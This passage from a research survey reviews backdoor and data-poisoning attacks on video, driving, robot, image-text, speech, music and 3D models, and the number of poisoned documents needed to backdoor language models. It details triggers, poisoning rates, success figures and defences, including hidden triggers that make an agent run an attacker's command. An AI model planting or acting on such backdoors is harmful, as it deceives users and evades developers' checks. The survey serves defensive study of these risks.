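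GPT-4o also did better with more frames. It flagged 2% of the videos when given one frame, 25% with eight and 52% with 16. Checking 16 frames took 12.6 seconds per video, compared with 2.8 seconds for one, and the time would keep rising for longer videos.

The 52% is hard to interpret because the researchers don't give a false alarm rate for this test. A warning about hidden malicious content could also make a model flag harmless videos. In a separate test, they asked a multimodal model whether the frames contained anything that wasn't in the prompt. It flagged 18% of 50 backdoored videos and 22% of 50 clean ones, so it was no better than guessing. This is unsurprising, since almost every video contains things that aren't in its prompt.

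The choice of targets probably also lowered the detection rates. A scene that turns gloomy breaks no ordinary content rule, so a moderation model could examine every frame and reasonably let it through. The detectors date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do better.

Wang and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the poisoned model for up to 100 passes on about 100 clean clips, a tenth of the size of the original training set. The backdoor's success rate stayed above 80% for all three versions, though a larger clean set might still work. They also tried to disable the trigger by inserting, covering or swapping parts of the prompt. Small changes left the backdoor active, and larger ones destroyed the prompt's meaning.

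### Freezing an interactive video

An interactive video model keeps receiving input from the user as it runs, while a text-to-video model receives its whole prompt before it starts. BadAction hides its trigger in the user's ongoing input, as a fixed sequence of four camera movements (straight, left, straight, right). Once a user has made these movements, the picture freezes and stops responding to further input.

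Wu and colleagues trained Astra, an interactive model built on the small version of Wan2.1, to freeze the video after a trigger. Each poisoned training clip plays normally up to the trigger and then repeats a single frame, whatever actions follow. The training set had only 100 first-person clips, and 37.5% of them were poisoned. The other poisoning rates they tried were all between 30% and 40%, so the results don't show whether a small share would be enough. They assumed an attacker who controls both the data and the training, including how heavily the poisoned clips count in the loss, and then uploads the model for others to use.

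To measure success automatically, they compared each sampled frame after the trigger with the one before it:

$$D=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{t=2}^{K}\Big(1-\text{SSIM}(f_{t-1},f_t)\Big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of frames, $f_t$ is a frame, and SSIM is a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. A video counted as frozen if $D$ was at most 0.27, the lowest value among 100 ordinary videos. By this measure, the attack succeeded 91.0% of the time. The threshold is lenient, since a perfectly still video would score 0, but the success rate was similar (89.6%) when ten volunteers judged the videos.

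The same frozen target was harder to activate with an image or a word than with an action. Five kinds of trigger in the starting image succeeded between 26% and 69% of the time, and a word in the prompt succeeded 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the action input was the most vulnerable of those they tested. They appear to have chosen training settings that suited the action trigger and used them for the others, so the real gap may be smaller. Triggers that combined an action with an image, a word or both succeeded 80% to 85% of the time.

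Wu and colleagues also report that BadAction preserves the quality of ordinary videos, but their own numbers don't support this. The video distance more than doubled, from 345.7 for the clean model to 759.1 for the backdoored one. They point out that 759.1 is close to the best score among the backdoored models they trained, which ranged from 758.1 to more than 2,000, but this shows only that BadAction did no more damage than the alternatives. Similarity between the frames and the prompt fell only slightly, from 85.1% to 82.3%, but that measure is calculated frame by frame and can stay high when the movement is wrong.

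The cause of the damage is unclear. More than a third of the training clips froze partway through, so the model may have learned to generate less motion in general. Fine-tuning on only 100 clips could also have damaged the model, even without the poison. Comparison with a model fine-tuned the same way on 100 clean clips would help separate these explanations, but the results don't clearly include that comparison.

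In a test on 100 triggered and 100 ordinary samples, with the false alarm rate set at 5%, two existing detectors missed many of the samples triggered by camera movements. T2IShield caught 50% of them and UFID caught 18%. On triggers in images or words, T2IShield had caught 86% to 100%, and UFID 34% to 54%. Adding a trigger word to the camera movements lowered the rates to 14% for T2IShield and 11% for UFID.

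Both detectors were designed for image generators and do not inspect actions, so their failure is only weak evidence that action triggers are hard to detect, though it does leave a gap in the available tools. A program could compare the user's camera commands with the movement in the video and raise an alarm when the picture stops responding. Users would also notice a frozen picture, and some might freeze it by accident, since straight, left, straight, right is an ordinary way to walk through a scene. How often this happens would depend on how closely the movements have to match the trigger, which Wu and colleagues don't report.

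### Erasing a rider from the road ahead

A backdoor that removes something from a driving system's predictions could be more dangerous than one that adds something. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) made a driving world model predict that an oncoming delivery rider in yellow would vanish from the road.

They attacked an open-source system with two parts. VaViM, the world model, takes frames from a car's front camera and predicts the frames that follow. VaVAM, the planner, uses VaViM's internal representation of that future to choose a path:

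$$H=F_\theta(X),\qquad \hat{A}=G_\phi(H,c)$$

$X$ is the set of observed frames, $F_\theta$ is the world model and $H$ is its representation of the future. The planner $G_\phi$ receives information about the road only through $H$. It combines $H$ with a route command $c$ to produce $\hat{A}$, a series of points for the car to drive through.

Each training example has four observed frames and four future frames. To poison one, Shuai and colleagues inserted the rider into the observed frames and left the future frames unchanged, so the rider approaches for four frames and then disappears. They adjusted the rider's size, position and lighting to suit each scene, including rain and night. Every frame looks plausible, and only the transition from the observed frames to the future ones is false. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general point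 that an unaltered training target can't be trusted if someone has changed the frames paired with it.

This is the only one of the three video attacks that assumes the attacker has access only to the data. The developer's clean fine-tuning data consisted of 28,130 examples from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. In the main experiment, each pass through the data included about 1,700 poisoned examples, which Shuai and colleagues count as 5%. They then froze the world model and trained the planner on clean driving paths.

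In the main test, the rider was visible in all four observed frames. The planner failed if it kept the car moving forward when it should have slowed down, yielded or stopped.

| World model's fine-tuning data | Rider missing from all four predicted frames | Planner fails to slow or stop | Both in the same clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
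| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

Nobody had tampered with the planner or its training data, so a developer who checked only that data would find nothing wrong. The planner had learned from clean recordings that a car can continue when the road ahead is clear, and it applied that rule to a false prediction. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it kept going in about 93% of the clips in which the rider vanished.

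The clean system also lost the rider in almost a fifth of the clips, and in two thirds of those the planner kept going. The backdoor made an existing error much more common, and a more accurate world model might make that error less often when clean. Shuai and colleagues used a small version of VaViM, and they do not clearly state how many clips the triggered test set contained.

The backdoor depended partly on how long the rider was visible. When the test also included clips with the rider in only some of the observed frames, the combined failure rate at 5% poisoning fell from 86.2% to 64.8%. The backdoor also affected other people on the road. The combined rate was 24.6% with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle. Both are well above the clean system's 12.5% for the yellow rider, but the researchers don't report the clean system's rates for the blue rider or the bicycle.

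Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. The poisoned model scored slightly better than the clean one on image quality and the accuracy of planned paths, probably because of normal variation between training runs. Shuai and colleagues did not test any backdoor detectors. A program that tracks objects from frame to frame might find the poisoned clips, because the rider disappears abruptly, but it would have to avoid flagging clips in which a rider passes behind a van or leaves the picture.

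The evidence for danger on the road is limited. The experiments covered one system, one camera view and one trigger, which the researchers edited into recorded images. No car, real or simulated, drove the planned paths, so the study measured no collisions. In a moving car, the system would keep receiving new frames and might recover, or it might erase the rider again each time. Many self-driving cars also have sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with lasers and might still detect a rider missing from the camera-based prediction.

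### World models that mislead a controller

Other researchers have simulated what can happen when a controller acts on a world model's poisoned predictions. Their world models are smaller than video generators and predict a compact internal state instead of pictures.

In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker publishes a world model and has no further access. The victim downloads it and uses it to train a controller on clean data, for a goal the victim chooses. The attacker therefore can't directly set what the controller does when the trigger appears. Instead, the trigger, such as a red patch in the camera image, makes the model represent the scene as one particular internal state. The attacker has altered the model to predict that, around that state, one action keeps things stable and every other action leads to an irreversible bad outcome. The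 controller visits the same state during normal training and learns to choose the attacker's action there, without ever encountering the trigger.

The attack worked best on two simulated bodies, a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. A controller trained with a clean model scored 958 at walking, while one trained with the poisoned model scored 961 without the trigger and 42 with it. The cheetah's scores, in the same order, were 874, 861 and less than 1. The trigger, a red patch, hardly affected controllers trained with clean models, so the patch alone did not cause these drops.

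When the victim trained the walker to run, a goal the attacker had not prepared for, the trigger still cut the score from 445 to 40, although only four of the six joints moved as the attacker intended. On a four-legged body, the backdoor was easier to notice because it lowered the score even without the trigger, from 697 to 519. However, a victim would need a clean model for comparison, and someone who downloads a model to avoid training one may not have it.

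Riaño and colleagues found that prediction error on clean data and other routine checks did not reliably distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. Moderate fine-tuning on clean data left the backdoor in place. More aggressive fine-tuning could remove it, but only after substantially worsening ordinary control. A detector could recognise the trigger during use, but a robot in motion must still act, and detection did not restore the correct behaviour.

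In these experiments, normal behaviour returned once the trigger disappeared. In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoor that can keep an agent carrying out the attacker's action after the trigger is gone. The trigger is a magenta sphere that appears in the scene for a limited time. They tested three kinds of agent on four sets of simulated tasks, and the backdoored agents kept at least 98.8% of their normal performance. No repair method they tried fully removed the attack without harming ordinary behaviour.

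How long the effect lasts depends on the agent's memory. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that two of the agents respond differently when the trigger disappears. R2-Dreamer continually updates an internal state, while TD-MPC2 uses only a limited window of recent observations. Unlike the attacker in Riaño and colleagues' work, TrojanWorld's attacker knows the victim's controller in advance and trains the world model against it. Huang and colleagues call the sphere a physical trigger because nobody edits the camera image, but they tested it only in simulation.

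An attacker can also poison the data a victim uses to adapt a world model. The survey describes SWAAP, which changes the recorded next states but not the starting states, actions or rewards. The adapted model performed worse on simulated control tasks. BadDreamer falsifies records in a similar way but adds a trigger, so the error appears only when the trigger is present.

### Robot data that becomes harmful in a world model

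Recording people as they operate robots is slow and expensive, so developers have started to use world models to generate extra training data from existing recordings. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) shows how a dishonest seller of recordings could exploit this. The seller makes small changes to the video frames only. The recordings show safe behaviour, and a robot trained directly on them should behave safely. But when a customer feeds them into a world model, it produces dangerous demonstrations for the robot to learn from.

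The altered frames cause the world model to generate the poisoned data, although the model has no backdoor and its weights don't change. A customer who inspects the purchased data is therefore checking it before the harmful content exists. The seller needs full access to the customer's world model to compute the changes to the frames, which is realistic when the weights are public.

The first of two attacks targets world models that follow text instructions. The changed frames make the model respond to a harmless instruction as if it were a dangerous one. For example, a request to put a toy train in a gift box produces a video of a robot arm putting a bomb in it. Rathbun and colleagues tested this on Cosmos-Predict 2.5, an openly available world model from Nvidia that they had fine-tuned on simulated robot tasks. They used nine objects that a robot could mishandle, including a knife that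 should stay out of a microwave and a bottle of oil that should stay off a stove. For each object and condition, they generated 20 videos and checked them by eye. The table shows success rates averaged over the nine objects.

| Camera position | Vague instruction | Specific instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar to the model | 33% | 23% |
| Familiar to the model | 10% | 4% |

The attack's success rate differed greatly between objects, which the averages don't show. With a gun, the attack succeeded every time in the most favourable condition and 10% of the time in the least favourable one. With dynamite or a fork, it never succeeded. Without the attack, the model mishandled the gun in 5% to 10% of videos and never mishandled the other objects.

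The model was easiest to mislead when it was uncertain about the scene or the request. A customer can reduce the risk by writing specific instructions, but the seller can choose objects and a camera position that are unfamiliar to the model. Even then, the attack usually failed. Many failed attacks still produced useless videos, in which the requested object appeared from nowhere or the scene changed completely, so a robot trained on them would probably learn badly.

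In several videos, a cheese grater turned into a steak just before the robot arm picked it up. The researchers counted these as successful attacks because a robot that copied the movement would pick up the real grater, but a person or program checking the videos might notice the change. The safety filter supplied with Cosmos did not flag any of the attacked videos, but it also allowed direct requests to pick up a handgun, so it was probably not designed to catch dangerous robot behaviour.

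The second attack targets world models that predict the result of a robot's actions. The altered frames include a trigger object and make the model's predictions deteriorate unless the robot takes one particular action. A robot that practises inside the world model learns to take that action whenever it sees the object. Rathbun and colleagues carried out the full attack in a simple simulated task where an agent must get past a wall. They altered 5% of the starting images and trained five agents. With the trigger present, these agents chose the attacker's action far more often than agents trained on clean images, and one example agent drove into a corner and stayed there. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents performed as well as the clean ones.

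The evidence is less complete for larger systems. On a version of Cosmos trained on real robot recordings, the altered frames damaged predictions more when the action was far from the attacker's choice, but the researchers did not train a robot on the results. They also could not complete the instruction-based attack on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and spoken or written requests into robot movements. Cosmos sometimes showed the arm gripping objects in impossible ways, and the program that converts videos into robot movements failed on the new scenes. These faults currently limit the attack, but they also limit the legitimate use of generated video to train robots, so developers have good reason to fix them.

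## Token-based image models, speech, music and 3D scenes

The driving world model that Shuai and colleagues attacked turns video frames into tokens and predicts what comes next, much as a chatbot does with text. Some image generators treat single pictures the same way. An encoder divides the picture into a grid and replaces each cell with a token from a fixed codebook. A transformer then learns to predict each token in the resulting sequence from the ones before it.

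OpenAI's first DALL·E worked this way in 2021. But a picture can take about a thousand tokens, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, so diffusion models took over. Token-based generators have since returned, partly because they let one model handle both text and pictures. A unified autoregressive model puts text and image tokens in a single sequence, so it can generate a picture and then text about it.

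### A trigger that produces a picture and a message

This shared sequence lets an attacker manipulate a picture and its accompanying text together, which an ordinary image generator doesn't allow. *Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called ToBAC, which plants backdoors that make a model draw a chosen symbol and then write a matching message. In one scenario, a request that contains the word "freedom" produces a picture with an anarchy symbol in it, followed by a sentence that praises anarchy and links to a website, neither of which the user asked for.

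In the data-only version, the attacker prepares sets of three items: a prompt with the trigger word, a picture that contains the symbol, and the message. Each set supplies one kind of training pair that teaches the model to answer the triggered prompt with the picture, and another that teaches it to answer the picture with the message.

The output of one pair is the input of the other, so no training example has to connect the trigger word to the message. When a user types the trigger, the model draws the symbol, and the tokens of that picture stay in its context. The model then produces the message, as it learned to do in response to the attacker's picture of the symbol.

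Braun and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Janus-Pro and Liquid, on 10,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned. They tested each model on 1,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 to look for the symbol in the picture and a keyword search to look for the message.

| Trigger and symbol | Model | Symbol in picture | Keyword in text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "proud", rainbow flag | Janus-Pro | 91.0% | 98.9% | 90.3% |
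| "freedom", anarchy symbol | Janus-Pro | 78.9% | 99.8% | 78.8% |
| "smart", pear logo | Janus-Pro | 21.7% | 32.4% | 20.3% |
| "proud", rainbow flag | Liquid | 58.8% | 79.2% | 48.4% |
| "freedom", anarchy symbol | Liquid | 59.4% | 94.8% | 57.2% |
| "smart", pear logo | Liquid | 32.8% | 69.6% | 28.3% |

The joint success rate on Janus-Pro averages 63.1% across three targets, but none of them was close to that figure. The attack worked well for two targets and mostly failed for the pear logo. On Liquid, the average is about 45%. The models' unfamiliarity with the pear logo might explain part of the failure but not all of it, because the clean models could barely draw the anarchy symbol on request either, and the attack trained them to produce it without much trouble.

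The poisoned models never produced the target for prompts without the trigger. Janus-Pro's ordinary images were about as good as after clean fine-tuning (FID 7.8 to 8.0, compared with 7.9), while Liquid's were slightly worse.

The message often appeared without the symbol. With "freedom" as the trigger, more than a third of Liquid's outputs contained the keyword but no anarchy symbol that the classifier could detect. Braun and colleagues suggest that faint traces of the symbol are enough to make the model produce the text. The message is also easier for a defender to catch than the symbol, since an ordinary filter can search for a web link.

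For a version of the attack that targets only pictures, the researchers also collected 48,000 human ratings, which broadly agreed with the classifier, but not for every target. For the rainbow flag on Janus-Pro, the classifier detected the flag in 86% of pictures, while people answered a definite yes in 67% of their ratings.

### Testing the link between picture and text

To check that the chain really runs through the picture, Braun and colleagues replaced the training pairs that taught the message. They did this for the rainbow flag, with these results:

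| What the model learned to answer with the message | Janus-Pro, both targets | Janus-Pro, no trigger | Liquid, both targets | Liquid, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A picture with the flag | 90.3% | 0% | 48.4% | 0% |
| An unrelated picture | 58.8% | 13.3% | 36.2% | 11.0% |
| The trigger prompt, with no picture | 22.7% | 0% | 14.8% | 0% |

Training the model to connect the trigger word directly to the message worked poorly, because in use a whole picture comes between the two, and the model hadn't been trained with one there. Training with unrelated pictures worked better, but the message then also appeared for people who hadn't typed the trigger.

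Because of this link, the symbol alone can also trigger the backdoor. Braun and colleagues showed the poisoned Janus-Pro model 300 new pictures of the anarchy symbol, some from the web and some from an image generator, without the trigger word. The model produced the attacker's message for 84% of them. Someone could therefore activate the backdoor by accident by uploading a photograph of graffiti that contains the symbol and asking about it.

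On Janus-Pro, the weight-based version of ToBAC did worse than data poisoning, although an attacker who has the model's weights would normally do better than one who can only supply data. Its joint success rate for the rainbow flag was 35.0%, compared with 90.3% for data poisoning. The gap comes from the design of the weight-based version, which uses no outside pictures and trains the model on what a clean copy draws when openly asked for the target. The clean Janus-Pro drew a recognisable rainbow flag only 43.6% of the time. A real attacker with the weights could use better pictures. On Liquid, the weight-based version averaged 55% over three targets.

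ToBAC appears to be the only study of backdoors in this kind of image generator, and its results vary a lot between models. On a third model, Emu3, data poisoning made the rainbow flag appear only 17.4% of the time and the anarchy symbol 13.2%. All of these experiments fine-tuned existing models, so they don't show what 100 poisoned samples would do during pretraining.

### Training pairs in both directions

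Braun and colleagues also found a defence against their own attack. Each poisoned picture appears in two training pairs, once as the answer to the triggered prompt and once as the input that leads to the attacker's message. The developer can train on every pair in both directions, so that the model learns to produce the text from the picture as well as the picture from the text. The model then learns two competing answers to the poisoned picture, the triggered prompt and the attacker's message, and the link between picture and message breaks down.

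In their tests on Liquid, the joint success rate fell from 57.2% to 2.4% for the anarchy symbol, from 48.4% to zero for the rainbow flag and from 28.3% to 7.8% for the pear. Ordinary image quality was slightly worse than in the undefended poisoned models, with an FID of about 12 instead of 11.

Some developers already train this way for other reasons. Chameleon, a unified model from Meta, was trained in both directions equally often. Many others use entirely separate datasets for generating images and describing them, which would leave the chain intact.

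The defence separates the message from the picture, but the model may still draw the symbol when it sees the trigger. It also works only if the developer controls the training, so it doesn't help with a model that someone else has tampered with. An attacker might also weaken the conflict by using different pictures of the symbol in the two kinds of pair. Braun and colleagues recommend training in both directions on visually similar pairs, which might cover this case, but their test used the same pictures in both kinds of pair.

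Scanning prompts is unlikely to help. The security scanners the researchers tried could not reliably detect either the common words or the Greek letter "ο", which looks like the Latin "o".

### Leaking a conversation through a picture

A shared context is also a risk in models that don't use image tokens. In a follow-up, *The Poisoned Conversation*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) attacked BAGEL and OmniGen2, two unified models that keep text and pictures in one chat but generate images by diffusion. The trigger is something private that the user mentions, such as a pregnancy, and it makes the model put an invisible mark in whatever picture the user asks for later. If the user posts that picture online, anyone who knows the mark can look for it, even if the model ran entirely on the user's own computer.

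Across 13 kinds of disclosure, the detector caught 70% of the marked pictures on average while wrongly flagging 1% of the unmarked ones. For depression on OmniGen2, it caught every case at the same false alarm rate. The signal is strong, but it is a poor way to single people out when the disclosure is rare. If 100 of 10,000 pictures came from chats that mentioned a pregnancy, the detector would flag about 70 of those and 99 of the rest. The attacker has to train the model and persuade people to download it, so the attack needs far more access than ToBAC's data-only version.

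### Speech generators

Many speech and music generators also predict tokens, so an attack like ToBAC might work on them, but hardly anyone has studied this. Only one published study seems to have planted a backdoor in a speech generator, and that model, StyleTTS 2, doesn't generate speech token by token.

*Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) covers several kinds of model and describes its speech attack as the first of its type. The backdoored StyleTTS 2 reads text aloud normally unless the text contains the word "Amazon", which makes it switch to a slow, sleepy voice. The words stay the same, so a transcript would not reveal the change.

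Suri and colleagues planted the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on sentences spoken by another speech generator, in a drowsy tone if they contained the trigger word and a neutral one otherwise. They varied the speakers so that the model would associate the tone with the word rather than with a particular voice.

The test used 200 sentences with a slot for a brand name. The model read each one in ten voices, with "Amazon" and with four other brands. The attack counted as a success if the Amazon version lasted longer than all four others. This happened 16.9% of the time before poisoning, roughly the one in five expected if the brand didn't affect length, and 98.7% of the time afterwards.

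This measure counts any difference in length, even one too small to hear, but a second test suggests that the change was large. For each sentence, even the shortest of the poisoned model's Amazon clips was at least as long as every clip from the other speech generators in the comparison. The model's general quality fell slightly, since it would have dropped from 15th to 20th on a public ranking.

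The attacker in this study trains and publishes the model. The poison consists of ordinary pairs of text and audio, so someone else who trained a model on a shared dataset containing them might get the same backdoor, but Suri and colleagues didn't test this.

Research on audio backdoors is much larger than this suggests, but most of it concerns models that take audio as input rather than generate it. *STEP* (2026), a detection method, describes the dominant setting as audio classification, such as recognising a spoken command or identifying a speaker. The models attacked in *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) take in speech and produce text, and one attack aims to make them output a fixed sentence instead of the correct transcript.

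In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that listen to speech so that a particular victim's natural voice activates a backdoor. The attacker doesn't need to add anything to the recording. The same kind of trigger might work on generators that take a recording as input, such as voice-cloning models, but nobody seems to have tried it.

### Noise that protects a voice

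Several tools add noise to recordings to stop people from cloning the speaker's voice. Whether this counts as data poisoning depends on how the imitator makes the clone.

Some imitators fine-tune a speech generator on recordings of the victim. Noise added to those recordings can spoil the resulting model, which is poisoning in the ordinary sense because the noise becomes part of the training data. *SafeSpeech* (2025) and *SceneGuard* (2025) are both designed for this case. SafeSpeech adds noise that is meant to go unnoticed and takes about 11 seconds to compute for each speaker. SceneGuard adds audible noise that suits the setting, such as airport sounds behind speech recorded at an airport. It kept 98.6% of the speech's intelligibility on a standard measure. It also reports a very large effect against cloning (2.18 standard deviations), but this figure doesn't measure how often a clone would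 still fool a listener.

Other imitators give a trained model a short clip and have it continue in the same voice, without further training. *CloneShield* (2025) disrupts this kind of cloning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so other people's voices can be cloned as easily as before. Its success is evidence that speech generators are sensitive to small changes in their input, which is a different weakness from learning from poisoned training data.

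Even the tools that do poison a model resemble Glaze more than Nightshade, since the damage stays in the imitator's own copy. They also share Glaze's main weakness: the imitator can clean the recording first. *De-AntiFake* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested protective noise against imitators who do this. Existing cleaning methods neutralised much of the noise but left distortions that still made the clones worse. The paper then added a step that uses the sequence of speech sounds to bring the cleaned recording closer to natural speech, and this defeated the protections more often than earlier methods had. *SafeSpeech* reports that its noise survives attempts to remove it, but an imitator can still choose a cleaning method after the noise has been added.

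### Music generators

No published study seems to have planted a trigger-activated backdoor in a trained music generator, though existing work covers several closely related problems.

*Mental Damage* (2026) attacks a music generation system by planting captions in its database, leaving the model unchanged. People often ask for music in vague terms, such as something calm to study to, so some systems look up detailed captions of similar music and add them to the prompt. When the system retrieves a planted caption, the generator correctly produces what the altered prompt describes. Deleting the planted captions would end the attack, whereas a backdoor in the model's weights would remain.

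HarmonyCloak, a tool for musicians, does act on training. Its aim is to make instrumental music "unlearnable", so that a model that trains on the music can't pick up its structure or style. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) gives the objective for a model that predicts music piece by piece:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\ -\log\prod_{t=1}^{T} f_\theta\big(x_t \,\big|\, x_{t-1}+\delta_{t-1},\dots,x_{t-p}+\delta_{t-p}\big)$$

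Here $x_t$ is the music at position $t$, $f_\theta$ is the model's probability for it given the previous $p$ positions, and $\delta$ is noise whose size limit $\epsilon$ keeps it inaudible. The expression after the minimum signs is the model's ordinary training loss. The method adjusts both the model's weights and the noise to make this loss small.

If the noise makes each next piece of music very easy to predict, the error is already close to zero and the model has almost nothing left to learn from the track. Many other attacks do the opposite and try to make the model's error large.

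HarmonyCloak therefore works more like removing the music from the dataset than like Nightshade. It has no false target, so it shouldn't corrupt what the model learns from other recordings. One musician's cloaked album would leave a large music generator about as good as before, except at imitating that musician.

*Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models* (2024) comes closest to showing that music models can absorb a hidden feature. Echoes embedded in the training audio carried over into the models' output. The echoes were meant to trace use of the data and involved no trigger, but an attacker who wanted a hidden feature in every output would need the same effect. *Silent Branding Attack* similarly needed image models to reproduce a logo that no caption mentioned.

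### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

Most attacks on 3D systems target reconstruction, in which a program turns photographs of a place into a scene that people can view from new angles. A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores the scene in a small neural network, while Gaussian splatting stores it as a large collection of soft coloured blobs. Both methods build each scene from scratch, adjusting the representation until it reproduces the photographs.

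Several attacks tamper with 3D scene reconstruction. IPA-NeRF and StealthAttack plant an illusion that appears only when someone views the scene from a chosen position, so the viewpoint serves as the trigger. GaussTrap (2025) does something similar by exploiting how Gaussian splatting adds new blobs during reconstruction. Poison-splat instead aims to increase the amount of computation that reconstruction requires.

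These results have little bearing on generative models. A model fitted to one scene has no general rule to corrupt, so an attacker who alters the photographs can damage only the reconstruction of that scene. A poisoned image generator, by contrast, produces the wrong output for prompts the attacker has never seen.

*GhostSplat* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) attacks feed-forward reconstruction models, which are closer to generators. Such a model trains once on many scenes, then turns a few photographs of any new place into a 3D scene in a single pass. People download and reuse the weights, so one backdoor can affect many scenes. *GhostSplat* appears to be the only published backdoor of this kind.

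The trigger is a faint wavy pattern on the input photographs, and the target is an object, a hole or a change of colour at a fixed point in the 3D scene. Gao and colleagues tested three models on scenes they had not used for poisoning. The target in each row below is a coloured object, but the strength and shape of the trigger varied.

| Model | Type of scene | Test scenes | Attack success rate |
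|---|---|---|---|
| pixelSplat | Homes | 200 | 96% |
| pixelSplat | Coastlines | 13 | 77% |
| DepthSplat | Homes | 38 | 79% |
| MVSplat | Homes | 40 | 75% |

No scene without the trigger produced the object. A separate version that cut a hole in the scene succeeded in all 20 test scenes. It also changed the geometry, moving the surface at that point far into the distance. A robot relying on the reconstruction might treat the path as clear, but the researchers did not test this with a robot.

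The attack exploits how these models judge distance. For each point $p$ in a photograph, the model considers a range of depths and gives each depth $d$ a score $C(p,d)$ for how well the views would match if the point were that far away. Normally the true depth gets the best score. Gao and colleagues model the trigger as a push towards the attacker's depth $d^*$, which wins once

$$G\varepsilon \ \ge\ C(p,d_{\text{true}})-C(p,d^*)$$

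where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the pattern and $G$ is how strongly the poisoned model has learned to react to it. An attacker can therefore use a fainter pattern by training a stronger reaction, up to the point where ordinary scenes suffer. Measurements inside MVSplat fit this account only partly. The trigger raised the probability of depths near the target from 1.5% to 8.2%, so most of the probability still lay elsewhere.

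The need for a coherent scene also restricts the attacker in a way that doesn't apply to single images. When Gao and colleagues tried to plant an object that was visible from one viewpoint and absent from another, the attack failed completely, but it worked when the object was consistent across views. For the same reason, removing anything inconsistent between views is useless as a defence. A program that did this erased an artificial object that appeared in only one view, but it left GhostSplat's target in place.

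GhostSplat requires a lot of access. With the same number of training steps in each test, the attack never succeeded at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, but its success rate was 75% when a quarter of the data was poisoned and 90% when half was. Longer training might reduce the share of poisoned data needed, but someone who contributes a few scenes to a shared dataset would probably fail. The attacker also has to get the pattern onto the victim's photographs, for instance by tampering with the software that processes them. When only one of the two input photographs had the pattern, the success rate fell to 56% or 5% of views, depending on which photograph had it.

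The researchers tested backdoor removal only on pixelSplat. Gentle fine-tuning on clean data left the backdoor working 60% to 80% of the time, while more aggressive fine-tuning removed it without measurable harm to ordinary scenes.

Text-to-3D generators invent an object from a prompt, whereas even a feed-forward model reconstructs a place that exists. No published study seems to have put a backdoor in a text-to-3D generator. Many of these systems first use an image generator to draw the object from one or more angles, so a backdoor in the image generator could carry over to the whole system. However, GhostSplat's failed experiment suggests that a target that looked different from each angle might be lost in the conversion to 3D.

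## How many poisoned samples are needed, and whether scale protects

The attacks on image, video and 3D models described so far used anything from ten poisoned examples to half of a training set. A larger training set protects a model if the attacker has to poison a fixed share of it, because even 0.1% of 600 million images is 600,000. It doesn't help if a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, and it gives the attacker more places to put them. The best evidence on which of these is true comes from text models.

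### About 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more data from that of a bigger model. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data, with three runs each, for a total of 72 models.

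The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted the backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoors also appeared at similar points in training, when the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

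A second experiment resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and used a different behaviour, switching from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

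Fine-tuning gave much the same result. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. They fitted this formula to the results:

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to achieve the same success rate when the dataset has 100,000 examples instead of 1,000. The formula gives a lower number of poisoned examples for 80% success than the tests did, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well, so only the weak dependence on $n$ should be taken seriously.

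*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a similar threshold with another fine-tuning attack, which taught models to answer "Sure" when a trigger was present. The rate of these answers rose to nearly 100% as the number of poisoned examples increased from 20 to 50. The trend was similar for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models with one and eight billion parameters.

### Limits of the 250 figure

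Gibberish is easy to teach, and Souly and colleagues measured it before the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to build a backdoor that was harder to teach, one that would survive this later training and make an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned a corpus of 100 billion tokens, trained models on it from scratch and then turned them into agents using only clean data.

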